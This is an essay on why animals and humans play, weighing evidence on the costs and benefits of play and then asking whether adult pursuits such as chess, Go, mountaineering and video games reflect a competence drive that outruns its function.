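Play is hard to define, because cubs wrestling for fun and adults fighting in earnest use many of the same moves. Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, proposed five criteria in 2005 that many researchers have since adopted. Held and Špinka (2011), in *Animal play and animal welfare*, give them roughly as follows:

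1. The behaviour is not fully functional, meaning that some of it contributes nothing to the animal's survival at the time.
2. The animal finds it rewarding in itself.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing, as when a kitten pounces long before it could kill anything.
4. The animal does it repeatedly, though not in the rigid way that a caged bear paces.
5. It begins when the animal is relaxed and faces no immediate threat.

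Any behavior that meets these criteria already passes the payoff test, since an animal working for an outside reward would not count as playing. The last criterion also makes it partly true by definition that play stops under stress.

Experiments can measure how much animals want to play. In 1963 William Mason and colleagues trained young chimpanzees to press different levers for food and for social contact. The chimpanzees worked about as hard for play as for fresh fruit, and harder than for petting or ordinary chow. Rats learned which arm of a maze led to a companion as quickly as they learned which arm led to food. They also preferred a playful companion to one that was friendly but had been drugged so that it didn't play, so company alone doesn't explain the attraction. But neither experiment shows that the animals wanted to get better at anything.

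In *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels* (2004), Nunes and colleagues describe putting boxes of different sizes near the burrows of young squirrels. The squirrels climbed larger boxes as the weeks went by, and the researchers took this as support for the idea that animals choose the play that challenges them most. But the squirrels were also growing, so a large box at the end may have been no harder for them than a small one at the start.

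### Five accounts of why animals play

The practice account goes back to Karl Groos, a German philosopher who applied natural selection to play in the 1890s. He argued that young mammals are born with unfinished skills and rehearse them through play. He rejected the older view that the young play because they have surplus energy, and argued instead that animals have a youth so that they can play. Burghardt later revived part of the older view. *The practicality of practice*, a paper that models play mathematically, recounts his suggestion that play is widespread among young mammals because their mothers' milk gives them a reliable supply of energy.

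Marek Špinka and colleagues proposed in 2001 that play trains animals for the unexpected. A somersaulting animal puts itself in a position where it can't see or move properly, and then has to recover. In *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, a review of play in sea lions, fur seals and walruses, Llamazares-Martín and Palagi note that players seem to enjoy this loss of control. That enjoyment is hard to explain by White's effectance, unless the pleasure comes from regaining control.

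According to the signal account, only an animal in good condition has resources to spare for play, so other animals can judge its condition by its play. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on play suggests that predators might avoid playful animals and potential mates might prefer them. The entry also gives an example of play as a by-product: dolphins blow bubbles to trap fish, and may keep blowing them when there are no fish.

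These accounts differ in what they lead one to expect.

| Account | Cost of play | Timing | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Can be high, if the skill is valuable | Before the animal needs the adult skill | Better at the skill it rehearsed |
| Training for the unexpected | Includes some falls and bruises | When a mishap would do little harm | Recovers better from accidents and shocks |
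| Signal of condition | Must be high enough that weak animals can't fake it | When others are watching | Depends on how others respond, so no skill is needed |
| Surplus energy | Close to nothing | When food is plentiful and the animal is safe | None expected |
| By-product | Low, or the price of a more useful trait | Whenever the useful trait is active | None from play itself |

Several explanations of play may be right, each about a different kind of play. Rats are known for play-fighting but house mice hardly do it, and Held and Špinka doubt that researchers will find one function that covers every species.

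Biologists often reject the by-product account because of play's drawbacks. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, an article on wild orangutans, gives the usual argument that play is so common, and has such large drawbacks, that it should have an adaptive value. Selection could act on play, since the amount of play is moderately heritable in at least two strains of mice. But the argument also assumes that selection could remove play without damaging something more valuable. If the appetite for play comes from the same mechanisms as an appetite for useful learning, an animal born without the appetite for play would do worse even if play itself were worthless, so the drawbacks and benefits of play need to be measured separately.

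### What play costs

Of the resources that play uses, time is the easiest to measure. Meerkats, small African mongooses that live in groups, play for about 3 per cent of their day. *Sex-Specific Variation of Social Play in Wild Immature Tibetan Macaques* reports that in several other social mammals the figure reaches 18 per cent for infants and 10 per cent for juveniles. Wrestling uses far more energy per minute than dozing, so the share of the day spent playing understates play's share of the energy an animal uses.

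Food limits how much meerkats play. In *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (2002), Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues gave wild meerkats extra food, and the fed animals played more than twice as much as the others. The food gave them more energy, but it may also have left them more time because they had less need to forage. A pup could also use the extra energy to grow. Sharpe, who led the experiment, writes in Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007) that pups bigger than their siblings later forage more efficiently and are more likely to become dominant and breed.

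Andreas Berghänel and colleagues found in 2015 that young Assamese macaques that did more running and climbing play grew less, and that males, which played more than females, lost more growth. The same study linked this play to faster gains in motor skill. Without a count of the animals' later offspring, nobody can say whether this trade-off benefits them.

Robert Harcourt recorded the most dramatic harm associated with play. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi report that he counted 102 sea lion attacks on young South American fur seals. Twenty-six of the attacks ended in a kill, and in 85 per cent of those the victims were playing in tidal pools. Death before breeding is a clear loss of fitness, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much playing raised the danger. To estimate that, we would need to know how long pups spend in the pools and how often sea lions catch pups that are resting there.

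Held and Špinka cite estimates of how much play reduces fitness in wild animals. The estimates range from negligible to substantial, depending on the species and the situation, and fur seals may be an extreme case. The by-product account is much easier to believe where play reduces fitness only slightly.

### Do playful animals do better?

Robert and Johanna Fagen studied brown bears on Admiralty Island, Alaska. Their fieldwork lasted ten years, according to the National Institute for Play, an organisation that promotes play. They recorded the health and behaviour of cubs and mothers during the cubs' first summer. How much a cub had played was the best predictor of whether it would survive the winter and the following summer. The Fagens suggest that play made the cubs more resilient to stress.

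Elissa Cameron and colleagues found something similar in feral horses. Foals that played more survived better and were in better condition as yearlings, even though they stopped suckling earlier. Their mothers lost more condition, so the mares bore part of the burden of their foals' play. In Belding's ground squirrels, Scott Nunes reported in 2014 that females that had played more as juveniles were more likely to raise a litter to weaning at a year old. This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns reproduction itself.

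All three findings are correlations that the animals' physical condition could explain. A strong, well-fed youngster has more energy for play, and it is also more likely to survive and breed whether it plays or not. Nunes and colleagues found that heavy squirrels played more than light ones. Among the horses, foals played more when their mothers invested more in them. The Fagens did better than most by comparing play with measures of health, but an observer on a riverbank can miss differences in the cubs' condition. Under the signal account, the same correlations would appear even if play taught these animals nothing.

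An experiment would have to change how much animals play without changing the rest of their lives. Sharpe thinks this is impossible even in captivity, because stopping young mammals from playing also disrupts everything else. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024), in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, tried a mild version in the wild. They randomly assigned 21 litters to three groups and analysed results for 115 squirrels. In one group, an observer walked toward squirrels whenever they played, until they stopped. In another, the observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish. They left the third group undisturbed.

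Interrupted squirrels played 2.2 times an hour, compared with 4.1 in the undisturbed group, and their bouts lasted about 10 seconds instead of 21. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes then tested caution by walking toward each squirrel and measuring their distance from it when it fled. Over the roughly two weeks when these squirrels do most of their playing, that distance grew by about 70 per cent in both comparison groups but by only 20 per cent in the interrupted one. The distance at which squirrels first noticed the person approaching showed a similar pattern, but fell just short of statistical significance.

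The researchers conclude that play helps young squirrels become cautious, but the interrupted squirrels may simply have learned that people are harmless. They had repeatedly seen a person walk straight at them at one metre per second and do no harm, and the test used the same approach. The group with walk-throughs partly controls for this, but those squirrels met people less often and were not the target. A test with a model hawk or a recorded alarm call would have been more convincing.

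### Meerkats and kittens

In *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, Sharpe (2005) looked for benefits of play and found none. She followed 45 pups from eight litters in the Kalahari Desert, marking their tails with coloured rings so that she could tell them apart during play. Meerkats depend on cooperation, and dominant animals do most of the breeding, so any social or fighting benefit of play ought to be valuable to them.

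Meerkat pups that played a lot were as aggressive as pups that played little, and pairs attacked each other over food as readily within ten minutes of playing together as at other times. Playful meerkats did not babysit more or stay longer with their group, and when they left home they did not go with their favourite playmates. The results on fighting are the strongest evidence against the idea that play is practice. Play-fighting did not improve later fighting, and animals that won dominance had played no more, and no more successfully, than the littermates they beat.

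In 1980, Tim Caro had similarly found that cats that grew up with toys hunted no better than cats that grew up without them. Kittens' stalking and pouncing look very much like practice for hunting, so this result is a reason not to infer a behavior's function from its appearance.

Play could still have a real benefit despite these results. Held and Špinka point out that a young animal may need only a minimum of play, perhaps to trigger the final development of its muscles. If all of Sharpe's pups had passed that minimum, differences in how much they played would not affect them later. Sharpe herself came to think that play most likely promotes growth of the cerebral cortex. However, a threshold also implies that some animals play well past the point where it helps, which wastes energy.

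Sharpe also concluded that play is unlikely to improve fighting or social bonds in any mammal, since it improves neither in meerkats, which need both so badly. That seems too strong, because Daniel Blumstein and colleagues found in 2013 that the yellow-bellied marmots that played most as juveniles were the most likely to gain high rank as adults. The marmot result is another correlation, but a study of eight meerkat litters in one desert can't settle whether play helps marmots.

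### Hunger, danger and age

Hungry or frightened animals mostly stop playing, which they would not do if the appetite for play ran unchecked. During a 22-day food shortage on the island of Cayo Santiago, play among free-living rhesus monkeys fell to a seventeenth of its former level. Young white-tailed deer that received a third less milk played 35 per cent less, and young rats pinned each other a third as often after a day without food. When the rains failed in Ethiopia, gelada monkeys played less and also switched from boxing and wrestling to gentler games with objects.

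Other threats also reduce play. Lambs play less for at least three days after castration, and rats play less when they smell a cat. Hungry and sick children play less too, and loss of play is one of the main signs of childhood depression. The surplus-energy account fits these findings well, but so does any account in which the benefit of play can be postponed. A squirrel has to avoid a hawk immediately but can wrestle the next day.

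The exceptions help to choose between the accounts. When Patrick Bateson and colleagues separated kittens from their mothers or reduced the mothers' milk, the kittens played more, which surplus energy can't easily explain. Bateson proposed that reduced maternal care signals hard times, when kittens must become independent early, so they should play while they still have food and protection. If he is right, kittens adjust their play to how soon they will need the benefit it provides. Caro's work on cats makes it hard to argue that this benefit is hunting skill.

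Play can also rebound after deprivation. Calves that have been confined gallop and buck more afterward than calves that were never confined. Young rats play more after a day alone, and also after time with a companion behind wire mesh, where they had company but could not wrestle, so they seem to have missed play in particular. This looks more like hunger than anything in the experiments on people, where praise for competence made them want more of the task. The interrupted squirrels showed no such rebound. On undisturbed mornings, they played about as often as the others.

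Age is the strongest limit on play. In most mammals, play increases through infancy, peaks in the juvenile period and then declines. Belding's ground squirrels do most of their playing in the first two weeks after they leave the burrow. The practice account predicts a decline with age, since an older animal has less to learn. But play would also decline if it ended at weaning, or if brain development ended it at a set age regardless of skill. Testing these explanations would require comparing animals of the same age that differ in ability, to see whether the more skilful ones stop playing sooner.

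### Children who make things harder

Meerkat pups wrestle their siblings. Children wrestle too, but they also invent rules that make easy things difficult, such as having to cross a room without touching the floor. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science loosely defines play as willingly pursuing "seemingly unnecessary costs" for idiosyncratic ends. Its examples of play with no obvious use include an eight-year-old chasing a pretend monster around the kitchen and an adult playing solitaire.

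Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, who study children's thinking, suggested in 2020 that such games are rewarding because they support thinking rather than learning. Even a silly problem gives a person something to form hypotheses and make plans about. A child who avoids stepping on the floor has to plan a route over the furniture, even though she learns nothing about floors. On this view, the goals can be arbitrary because the value lies in pursuing them. The encyclopedia calls the idea speculative.

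Growth offers a simpler explanation. A child who can cross a room without thinking has nothing left to improve at, and a new rule gives her something. The two explanations predict different behavior once she has mastered the furniture route. If she wants to improve, she should make up a harder rule or lose interest. If planning is enough to keep her interested, a new route of the same difficulty should work equally well. A child who mainly wanted to perform well would never have added the rule, which suggests that self-imposed difficulty is poor evidence for a drive to feel successful and better evidence for another facet of competence.

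Much of young children's play tracks what they can learn. In a 2015 experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, 11-month-old babies saw a toy appear to pass through a wall or float in mid-air. When given the toy afterwards, babies who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it. They chose actions that could test what they had seen. Older children explore longer when the evidence leaves them more uncertain, and explore more when an adult's behaviour suggests there is more to find out. These children respond to the amount of information available, apparently regardless of whether it is useful.

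Developmental psychologists also study mastery motivation, typically by timing how long an infant keeps working at a toy that is slightly too hard. This persistence is closer to White's effectance than wrestling is, and it starts before anyone could have taught the child to value achievement. It can show that she wants to succeed even without a prize. But because she has not yet mastered the toy, it does not show whether she would continue after succeeding many times.

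Evidence for lasting benefits is as weak in children as in meerkats. Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed research on pretend play in 2013 and found little sign that it improves language, social skills or the ability to plan and control behaviour. Knowable Magazine's *The puzzle of play* reports that Schulz and a colleague likewise wrote that pretend play has no definitive long-term benefits. However, nearly all children pretend, so the threshold problem applies here too. Researchers can compare children who pretend a lot with those who pretend somewhat less, but hardly ever with those who don't pretend at all.

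### Play that continues into adulthood

Adult humans play chess, climb rocks and do crosswords. Studies of other species suggest that adult play has uses beyond practice for adulthood, which weakens the case that these pastimes reflect a drive that has outlived its purpose. Adult bonobos and ring-tailed lemurs play often, and Llamazares-Martín and Palagi connect adult play with tolerant societies, in which animals don't settle most of their relationships by fighting. Adult gorillas, whose males compete fiercely, seldom risk it. Bonobos also play more just before feeding, when tension in the group is high. This suggests an immediate social use and fits poorly with the rule that play begins in a relaxed animal.

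A social function could explain charades, but it explains solitaire less well. The most likely functional explanation for solitary play is that humans need new skills throughout life. A ground squirrel needs roughly the same abilities at two years old as at one, whereas a person may have to learn a new tool, trade or language at forty. Selection might therefore have favoured adults who kept some of a child's willingness to try things for fun. This is plausible, but animal studies can't test it because the species with the best data mostly stop playing as adults.

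Food and safety may also affect how much people play. Hunger and danger suppress play in most mammals, and many people now live with little of either. Meerkats more than doubled their play when researchers fed them. A human appetite for play that was well regulated on a Pleistocene diet might therefore take up far more of the day now, even if the appetite itself hasn't changed. Abundance can't be the whole explanation, because domestic sows and sheep also have plenty to eat and seldom play as adults. It would have to act on a species in which adulthood already no longer suppressed play as strongly.

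### Play and the four tests

A useful competence drive should subside once an animal has enough skill, and this is easiest to judge in ground squirrels. They appear to meet the standard, since they play hard for about two weeks and then largely stop, but nobody knows whether they stop because they have become skilful. Humans seem to keep playing past that point, but a person who moves from one game to the next may still lack skill at each, as the player of a Soulslike game does.

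The seal pups and the stunted macaques show that play can harm animals, and the response to hunger shows that animals play less when the harm would be greatest. Neither finding shows whether the benefits of play outweigh the harms over a lifetime. To test that, researchers would need to change how much animals play early in life, then count their surviving offspring years later. The bear, horse and squirrel studies measured survival or breeding but didn't change how much the animals played. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes changed play but followed the squirrels for only two weeks. If the benefits stop at a threshold, play could help the average pup overall even though its last hour of play does more harm than good, and whether the drive goes too far depends on that last hour.

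Captivity roughly approximates a change of environment. A house cat fed from a tin still stalks a piece of string, and Held and Špinka note that captive animals may never need the skills that play is supposed to sharpen. The cat's play therefore does not depend on those skills being useful. But the cat cannot know that it will never have to hunt, and its ancestors had no need to evolve a way of knowing. Its owner also feeds it and keeps predators away, which removes most of the disadvantages that would make playing a mistake. A human adult, by contrast, can often tell that a skill will never be useful to her, and she has to use her own time and resources to practise it.

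## Adults who pursue skill at a cost

Adults give up evenings, savings and occasionally their lives for skills that nobody needs them to have. Their motives are harder to interpret than a young animal's, because a man who spends his holidays on a frozen mountain may want admiration, company or a rest from his job, while a kitten chasing string is probably not trying to impress anyone.

### Chess and Go after the computers

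IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2009 a program on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster level. Far more people have taken up chess since then, even though anyone who played only to find the best moves could leave that to a phone. The online chess site Chess.com had one million members in 2010 and ten million in 2014, according to its own *Chess Stats* (2025). It passed 100 million in December 2022 and reached 250 million in early 2026, according to its announcement *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026).

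Membership overstates interest, since many people open an account and never return. Activity is a better measure, and it has also grown. In the first quarter of 2026, an average of 9.7 million people used the site each day, 17.7 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the company's *The Board Report* (2026). *State of Chess* (2026) counts 23 million games on a single day that February, excluding games against programs. In tournament chess, the number of active players with an international rating almost doubled in the five years to about 2013, according to Doggers in *FIDE Statistics Suggest That Chess Is On The Rise*.

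The superiority of computers clearly didn't put people off chess, though it didn't necessarily make the game more attractive. Pandemic lockdowns, the television series *The Queen's Gambit* and a site that tracks how many days in a row its members have played also contributed to the game's growth.

Participation in Go, by contrast, has fallen, at least in Japan. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The International Go Federation's *2016 Go Population Survey* (2016) closed eleven days before the match, but it asked national associations to estimate their numbers, so it is only a rough baseline. According to the Sasakawa Sports Foundation, Japan's 2022 leisure white paper found that 1.5 per cent of adults played Go. A later edition, the Japan Productivity Center's *レジャー白書2026* (2026), gives a figure of 1.0 per cent for 2025. That is only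 about 33 of the 3,279 people surveyed, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Go was also declining in Japan long before AlphaGo. *Sharp rise in go popularity in Japan* (2010), a forum post about earlier white papers, gives 5.6 million players in 1994 and 2.5 million in 2008. The estimate jumped to 6.4 million in 2009 after the counting method changed, so these figures are shaky too. The Nihon Ki-in's *2024年度事業報告* (2025), the annual report of Japan's main Go association, links a fall of about 10 per cent in visitors at one of its Tokyo centres to an ageing fan base.

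Figures from Taiwan fit the AlphaGo explanation better. Taipei Times (2022) reports that between 61 and 68 people a year signed up for the professional Go exam from 2013 to 2017, then 52 in 2018 and 45 to 47 a year after that. Taiwan had fewer teenagers by then, but the timing suggests that AlphaGo contributed to the drop. But these candidates wanted to play Go professionally, and a person can give up on a career in Go without losing interest in playing.

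Lee is the best-known person to have become discouraged. He retired in 2019, saying that even the top human player could no longer be the best. In Asia Business Daily's interview *Lee Sedol*, he said that AI had made him question whether the game was really so valuable. smatovic's *Article* (2026), a chess forum post, reposts his remarks to MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an answer key was not art. Yet in *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that Go became more popular in Korea after the match, though he was writing on Google's own website.

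Other Go professionals studied the superhuman programs. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (2025) analysed 749,190 moves and found that professionals played better after such a program appeared, with the largest gains among the young. Professionals now train daily by copying a program's suggestions, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. This is evidence of continued effort but not of competence motivation, because they earn their living by beating one another.

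Amateurs can hardly be playing chess for income. Nor does chess seem to build many skills they could use later. In a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools, published in 2016, John Jerrim and colleagues found that children who had received a year of chess lessons were no better at mathematics a year later. Friendship explains a club night better than it explains a three-minute game against a stranger. Status is harder to rule out because every player has a public rating, although an average rating among millions of strangers impresses few people.

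The site also uses the rating to pair people of similar strength, so a player who improves meets stronger opponents and keeps losing about half the time. This makes the sufficiency test difficult to apply to chess.

Strong chess programs are a weaker test of how changed surroundings affect the drive for mastery than they first appear. Only a few professionals have ever made a living from chess, so the programs did not take away its usefulness. They took away the chance to be the best player, human or machine, which mattered to Lee but was never open to the rest. Players still compare themselves with other people, as runners do even though cars are faster.

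### Skills that once had a use

Knitting is a clearer example. Handmade clothes once kept families warm, but warm factory-made clothes now cost less than good wool. The Japanese white paper shows how many people still do such activities for leisure.

| Activity in Japan, 2025 | Took part at least once | Average times in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1.0% | 18.2 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 4.2% | 18.1 |
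| Mountain climbing | 4.6% | 5.0 |
| Knitting, weaving and handicrafts | 7.4% | 29.4 |
| Online games, including social games | 14.2% | 80.8 |
| Video games at home | 20.9% | 52.7 |

Knitting, weaving and handicrafts have about seven times as many participants as Go, and those participants return to them more often. These crafts have therefore survived the loss of most of their original use, which is the pattern the test of changed surroundings is meant to detect. But people can also knit to make presents or to relax, and someone who has made the same scarf for twenty years is not trying to become a better knitter. The survey measured how often people knit but not whether they want to improve, so its results can't show whether they are attached to competence or simply enjoy the craft.

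### High mountains

Most mountain climbing is safe. Most of the 4.6 per cent of Japanese people who went in 2025 were on day walks. On the highest peaks, however, the risk is large enough to matter biologically.

Raymond Huey and colleagues (2020) studied people attempting Mount Everest for the first time, excluding hired workers. Between 1990 and 2019, the share who reached the summit rose from about a third to about two thirds, while the death rate stayed at around 1 per cent. A healthy forty-year-old in a rich country has a one or two in a thousand chance of dying in a given year, so a few weeks on Everest carry as much risk of death as several years of ordinary life. Eighteen people died on the mountain in 2023, then a record, and eight died in 2024.

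Other mountains are deadlier. By 2022, 365 people had reached the summit of Annapurna I in Nepal and 72 had died on the mountain. That ratio overstates the danger to each climber because it leaves out everyone who turned back and survived, but the mountain is still dangerous. The risk is better documented for BASE jumpers, who parachute from cliffs. Kjetil Søreide and colleagues found nine deaths in 20,850 jumps from one Norwegian cliff, or about one in 2,300. At that rate, someone who makes 200 jumps has about an 8 per cent chance of being killed.

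Competence is only part of what people seek on Everest. Roughly a third of those who have died there were hired workers, mostly Sherpas, who went for the wages. Paying clients have guides, bottled oxygen and fixed ropes, and some want to *have climbed* Everest more than they want to climb well. The economist George Loewenstein, who read mountaineers' accounts for a 1999 paper, found that they described long stretches of cold, boredom and fear, with little pleasure. He thought climbers cared about mastery, but also about proving something to themselves and finishing what they had started. The wish to finish may be the most dangerous of these motives, because it keeps people climbing past their agreed turnaround time.

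In a 2005 questionnaire study by William Farthing, both men and women preferred partners who took physical risks to help others, but they did not prefer partners who took risks merely for sport. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that taking risks attracts mates. It does not rule out an indirect version, in which a climber wins respect from other climbers and the respect later proves useful.

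The evidence for escape from frustration is better. Matthew Barlow, Tim Woodman and Lew Hardy (2013) compared mountaineers with skydivers. Skydivers mainly sought sensation. Mountaineers more often felt that they lacked control over their emotions and their lives, and they expected climbing to give them some of that control. They resemble people Deci and Ryan would describe as compensating for an unmet need, but Barlow and colleagues measured the lack of control instead of inferring it from the climbing.

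A high death rate does not by itself show that climbing lowers reproductive success overall. An expedition with a 1 per cent risk of death reduces the number of children a climber can still expect to have by about 1 per cent, and a slight gain in reputation could make up for that. Many climbers are also past forty and will have no more children, though the children they have may still need them. Twenty such expeditions, however, carry a combined 18 per cent risk of death, and the twentieth probably adds little to a climber's reputation. The case that the drive outruns its function is therefore stronger for people who go on many such expeditions than for those who go once.

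### Video games and the supply of competence

Video game players get constant feedback on whether they are improving, while climbers get little from a mountain. Scott Rigby and Richard Ryan describe several layers of this feedback in *Glued to Games* (2011): an enemy flinches at each hit, a run of good moves builds up a bonus, and points accumulate over weeks into higher levels and new powers. Designers also raise the difficulty as the player improves. Few jobs or school lessons provide positive feedback as quickly or as often.

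In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006), Ryan, Rigby and Andrew Przybylski tested whether feeling competent is part of the appeal of games. Among 89 students who played *Super Mario 64*, those who felt more competent and more free to choose their actions enjoyed it more and were keener to play again. In the next experiment, 50 people played both an acclaimed *Zelda* game and a poorly reviewed one based on the film *A Bug's Life*. Players preferred *Zelda*, and differences in felt competence and autonomy largely accounted for the preference. In a survey of 730 people who played online games with others, closeness to other players also mattered. Friendship is therefore a rival explanation for the appeal of online games, but it can't explain why some students enjoyed playing *Super Mario 64* alone more than others did.

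These experiments measured how competent people felt, which may not match their actual skill. In many games, the character gets stronger even if the player doesn't improve. In *Progress Quest*, a 2002 parody, the player does nothing after creating a character, while the program fights every battle and displays the rising numbers. Later "idle games" work in much the same way, and people play them in earnest. Someone who enjoys watching those numbers rise is responding to a sign of growing competence without becoming more competent.

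Studies that tracked people's play have found little sign that playing more video games lowers wellbeing, as it would be expected to if games fed a runaway drive. Early studies asked people how much they played, which people estimate badly. Niklas Johannes, Matti Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) got records of play from two game companies and matched them to surveys of 3,274 players. Those who played more reported slightly higher wellbeing. Vuorre and colleagues then followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks and found that playing more had almost no effect either way. They calculated that a typical player would need to play about ten more hours a day before noticing a difference. Nick Ballou and colleagues (2025), who used logs of Nintendo games from 703 American adults, also found no relation between hours played and wellbeing. Wellbeing was related to whether people thought gaming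 had been a good use of their time.

People who agree to share their records may be unusually contented, and an average can hide serious harm to a few. One natural experiment, by Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues (2024), used the lotteries through which Japanese shops sold scarce game consoles during the pandemic. Winning a lottery improved people's mental wellbeing, though the benefit shrank beyond about three hours of play a day.

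These results remove the most obvious sign of harm for the great majority of players. But they measure wellbeing, not fitness, and a pastime could make people happy and still leave them with fewer children.

Many people readily stop playing games. In South Korea, the share of the population who play video games fell by 9.7 percentage points in one year, to 50.2 per cent, according to Asia News Network's *Game over?*, which links the fall to streaming, short videos and the rising cost of playing. People increasingly watch others play. Watching offers the spectacle and the company without the practice, so becoming good at the game can't have been the main attraction for those who switched.

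### When players can't stop

The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder as a diagnosis, and its definition comes close to the cost test. A person with the disorder has lost control over playing, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite the harm it causes, normally for at least a year.

Estimates of how common gaming disorder is depend heavily on how researchers find their subjects. Matthew Stevens and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies and estimated a prevalence of about 3 per cent, or about 2 per cent among the studies with better sampling, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 17 per cent for the lower figure. Przybylski, Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama (2017) used stricter criteria, including distress, in samples totalling nearly 19,000 people, and concluded that between 0.3 and 1 per cent might qualify for a diagnosis.

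Most people who play games control their gaming, and the few who lose control may want something other than skill. In a second 2017 study, the same three researchers surveyed 5,777 American adults twice, six months apart. People whose needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness went unmet in daily life showed more symptoms later, and people who started with more symptoms later found those needs less well met. A man who fails at work and succeeds at a game has good reason to return to the game, but the more he plays, the less chance he has of succeeding at work. His gaming would then be compensation, like the mountaineers' climbing, and his appetite for success might be ordinary.

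### Harmonious and obsessive passion

In 2003, Robert Vallerand, a psychologist in Montreal, distinguished two kinds of passion that can occur in any of these pastimes. He defined a passion as a strong inclination toward an activity that people love, think important and give time to. People with a *harmonious* passion have taken up the activity freely and can put it down when they need to do something else. With an *obsessive* passion, their self-respect or acceptance by others has come to depend on the activity, and they feel that they must go on.

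Vallerand and colleagues asked cyclists in Quebec about their passion in summer and checked in winter who was still riding. Those who had kept riding on icy roads had reported more obsessive passion than those who had stopped, but the two groups did not differ in harmonious passion. In a 2006 study of dance students by Blanka Rip and colleagues, the obsessive dancers suffered longer from chronic injuries, partly because they kept dancing while hurt. Przybylski and colleagues surveyed video game players in 2009 and found that those with little satisfaction in the rest of their lives were more likely to have an obsessive passion for games and to feel tense after playing.

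The people who most clearly pursue a skill to their own detriment are therefore often those whose motive is least clearly competence. A cyclist who rides through the winter may love cycling no more than one who takes the bus, but ride because a day without cycling makes him feel worthless. If so, the excess comes from his self-respect being tied to cycling, and may not come from his desire to improve. The evidence is mostly correlations from questionnaires, though, and someone who has just ridden home through a snowstorm may describe himself as obsessive because of what he has done.

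### Achievement and number of children

The number of children these people have would be the most direct evidence about function. In small societies, skill and reputation do seem to go with having more children. Men of the Meriam people, in the Torres Strait, hunt sea turtles at some risk and give away nearly all the meat at feasts. Eric Alden Smith and colleagues (2003) found that these hunters had more surviving children than other men. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies and found a correlation of 0.19 between status, including a reputation for hunting, and reproductive success. Status accounted for under 4 per cent of the variation in men's reproductive success, but selection can act on even smaller effects over many generations.

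A drive to excel may therefore have helped people reproduce by raising their status, even when the skill brought in little food. If so, the climber's wish to be admired is compatible with the functional explanation and could be how the drive served its function.

Evidence from rich countries is mixed. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet (2008) found that among British people born in 1958, men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer of them were childless, while women with higher incomes had fewer children. Vegard Skirbekk and Morten Blekesaune (2014) found that more conscientious Norwegian women had fewer children. Conscientiousness includes striving for achievement, but also tidiness and planning ahead, and careful people may be better at using contraception.

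No comparable figures exist for chess players, high-altitude climbers or heavy video game players, so the claim that these pastimes reduce reproductive fitness is a guess. Such figures wouldn't settle much by themselves, since shyness may lead men both to play more games and to have fewer children. Contraception has also weakened the connection between being attractive and having a family, so a drive could work exactly as it did in the Pleistocene without any visible effect on birth records.

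### Wanting the struggle

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but refuses to carry it there. She accepts a less efficient method because it makes the game possible. By this definition, much of mountaineering is a game, since a climber who wants to reach the summit will turn down a helicopter.

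Suits's definition explains why people kept playing chess after Deep Blue. Players wanted to solve the problem themselves, so a computer that could solve it didn't remove their reason to play. The definition also suggests that the payoff test is a little naive, since "no outside payoff" describes a game's design as much as the player's motive.

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people play because they value winning, from striving play, in which they temporarily take on the goal of winning because they want the struggle. Striving players must really try, because half-hearted play isn't absorbing, but they can drop the goal without regret when the game ends. Part of Nguyen's evidence is that some choices make sense only if people play this way. A striving player may refuse to read a strategy guide that would let him beat his wife every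 time, because it would spoil the game for both of them. In Twister, people enjoy falling over, but only if they were trying to stay upright.

If Nguyen is right, an observer can easily mistake a temporary goal for a fixed one. A Soulslike player who dies forty times to the same enemy looks like someone who cares about nothing else, but an hour later he may be making dinner and not thinking about the fight. If he can let go of the goal when the game ends, neither beating that enemy nor the skill it takes has become an end in itself for him. An observer can't tell whether he can let go just by watching him play, however long the session.

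The player may still have a lasting desire for struggle, because he will probably want another one next week. He may want it as a way to relax or to spend time with friends, and then he should give it up when something else does that better. Or he may want it whatever else it brings, in which case struggle is an end in itself and each game is a means to it. Nguyen's account allows for both.

It also isn't clear how many people play in Nguyen's way. Chess sites close many accounts for cheating, and someone who secretly consults a program during a game wants the win without the struggle. Lee Sedol could hardly treat winning at Go as a temporary goal after devoting his childhood and career to the game. Nguyen himself warns of "value capture", in which people bring a simple score into the rest of their lives and let it replace what they cared about. For example, someone who started walking for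 her health may end up pacing her bedroom at midnight to reach a step count.

### Too much striving, and striving at the wrong thing

A woman who paces her bedroom to raise her step count is now pursuing the wrong target, the count itself. She may not be walking too much, since another few hundred steps will do her no harm. A violinist who practises until she damages her hand is developing a real and useful skill but practises too much. Both could count as cases of a drive outrunning its function.

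An idle game is similar to the step count, because a player may spend only ten minutes a day on it and still gain no skill. For a climber who is already very good, a twentieth expedition to a high mountain seems more like the violinist's practice. Gaming disorder can involve both patterns, but a person with an ordinary amount of striving may also put all of it into games when the rest of their life offers no chance to succeed.

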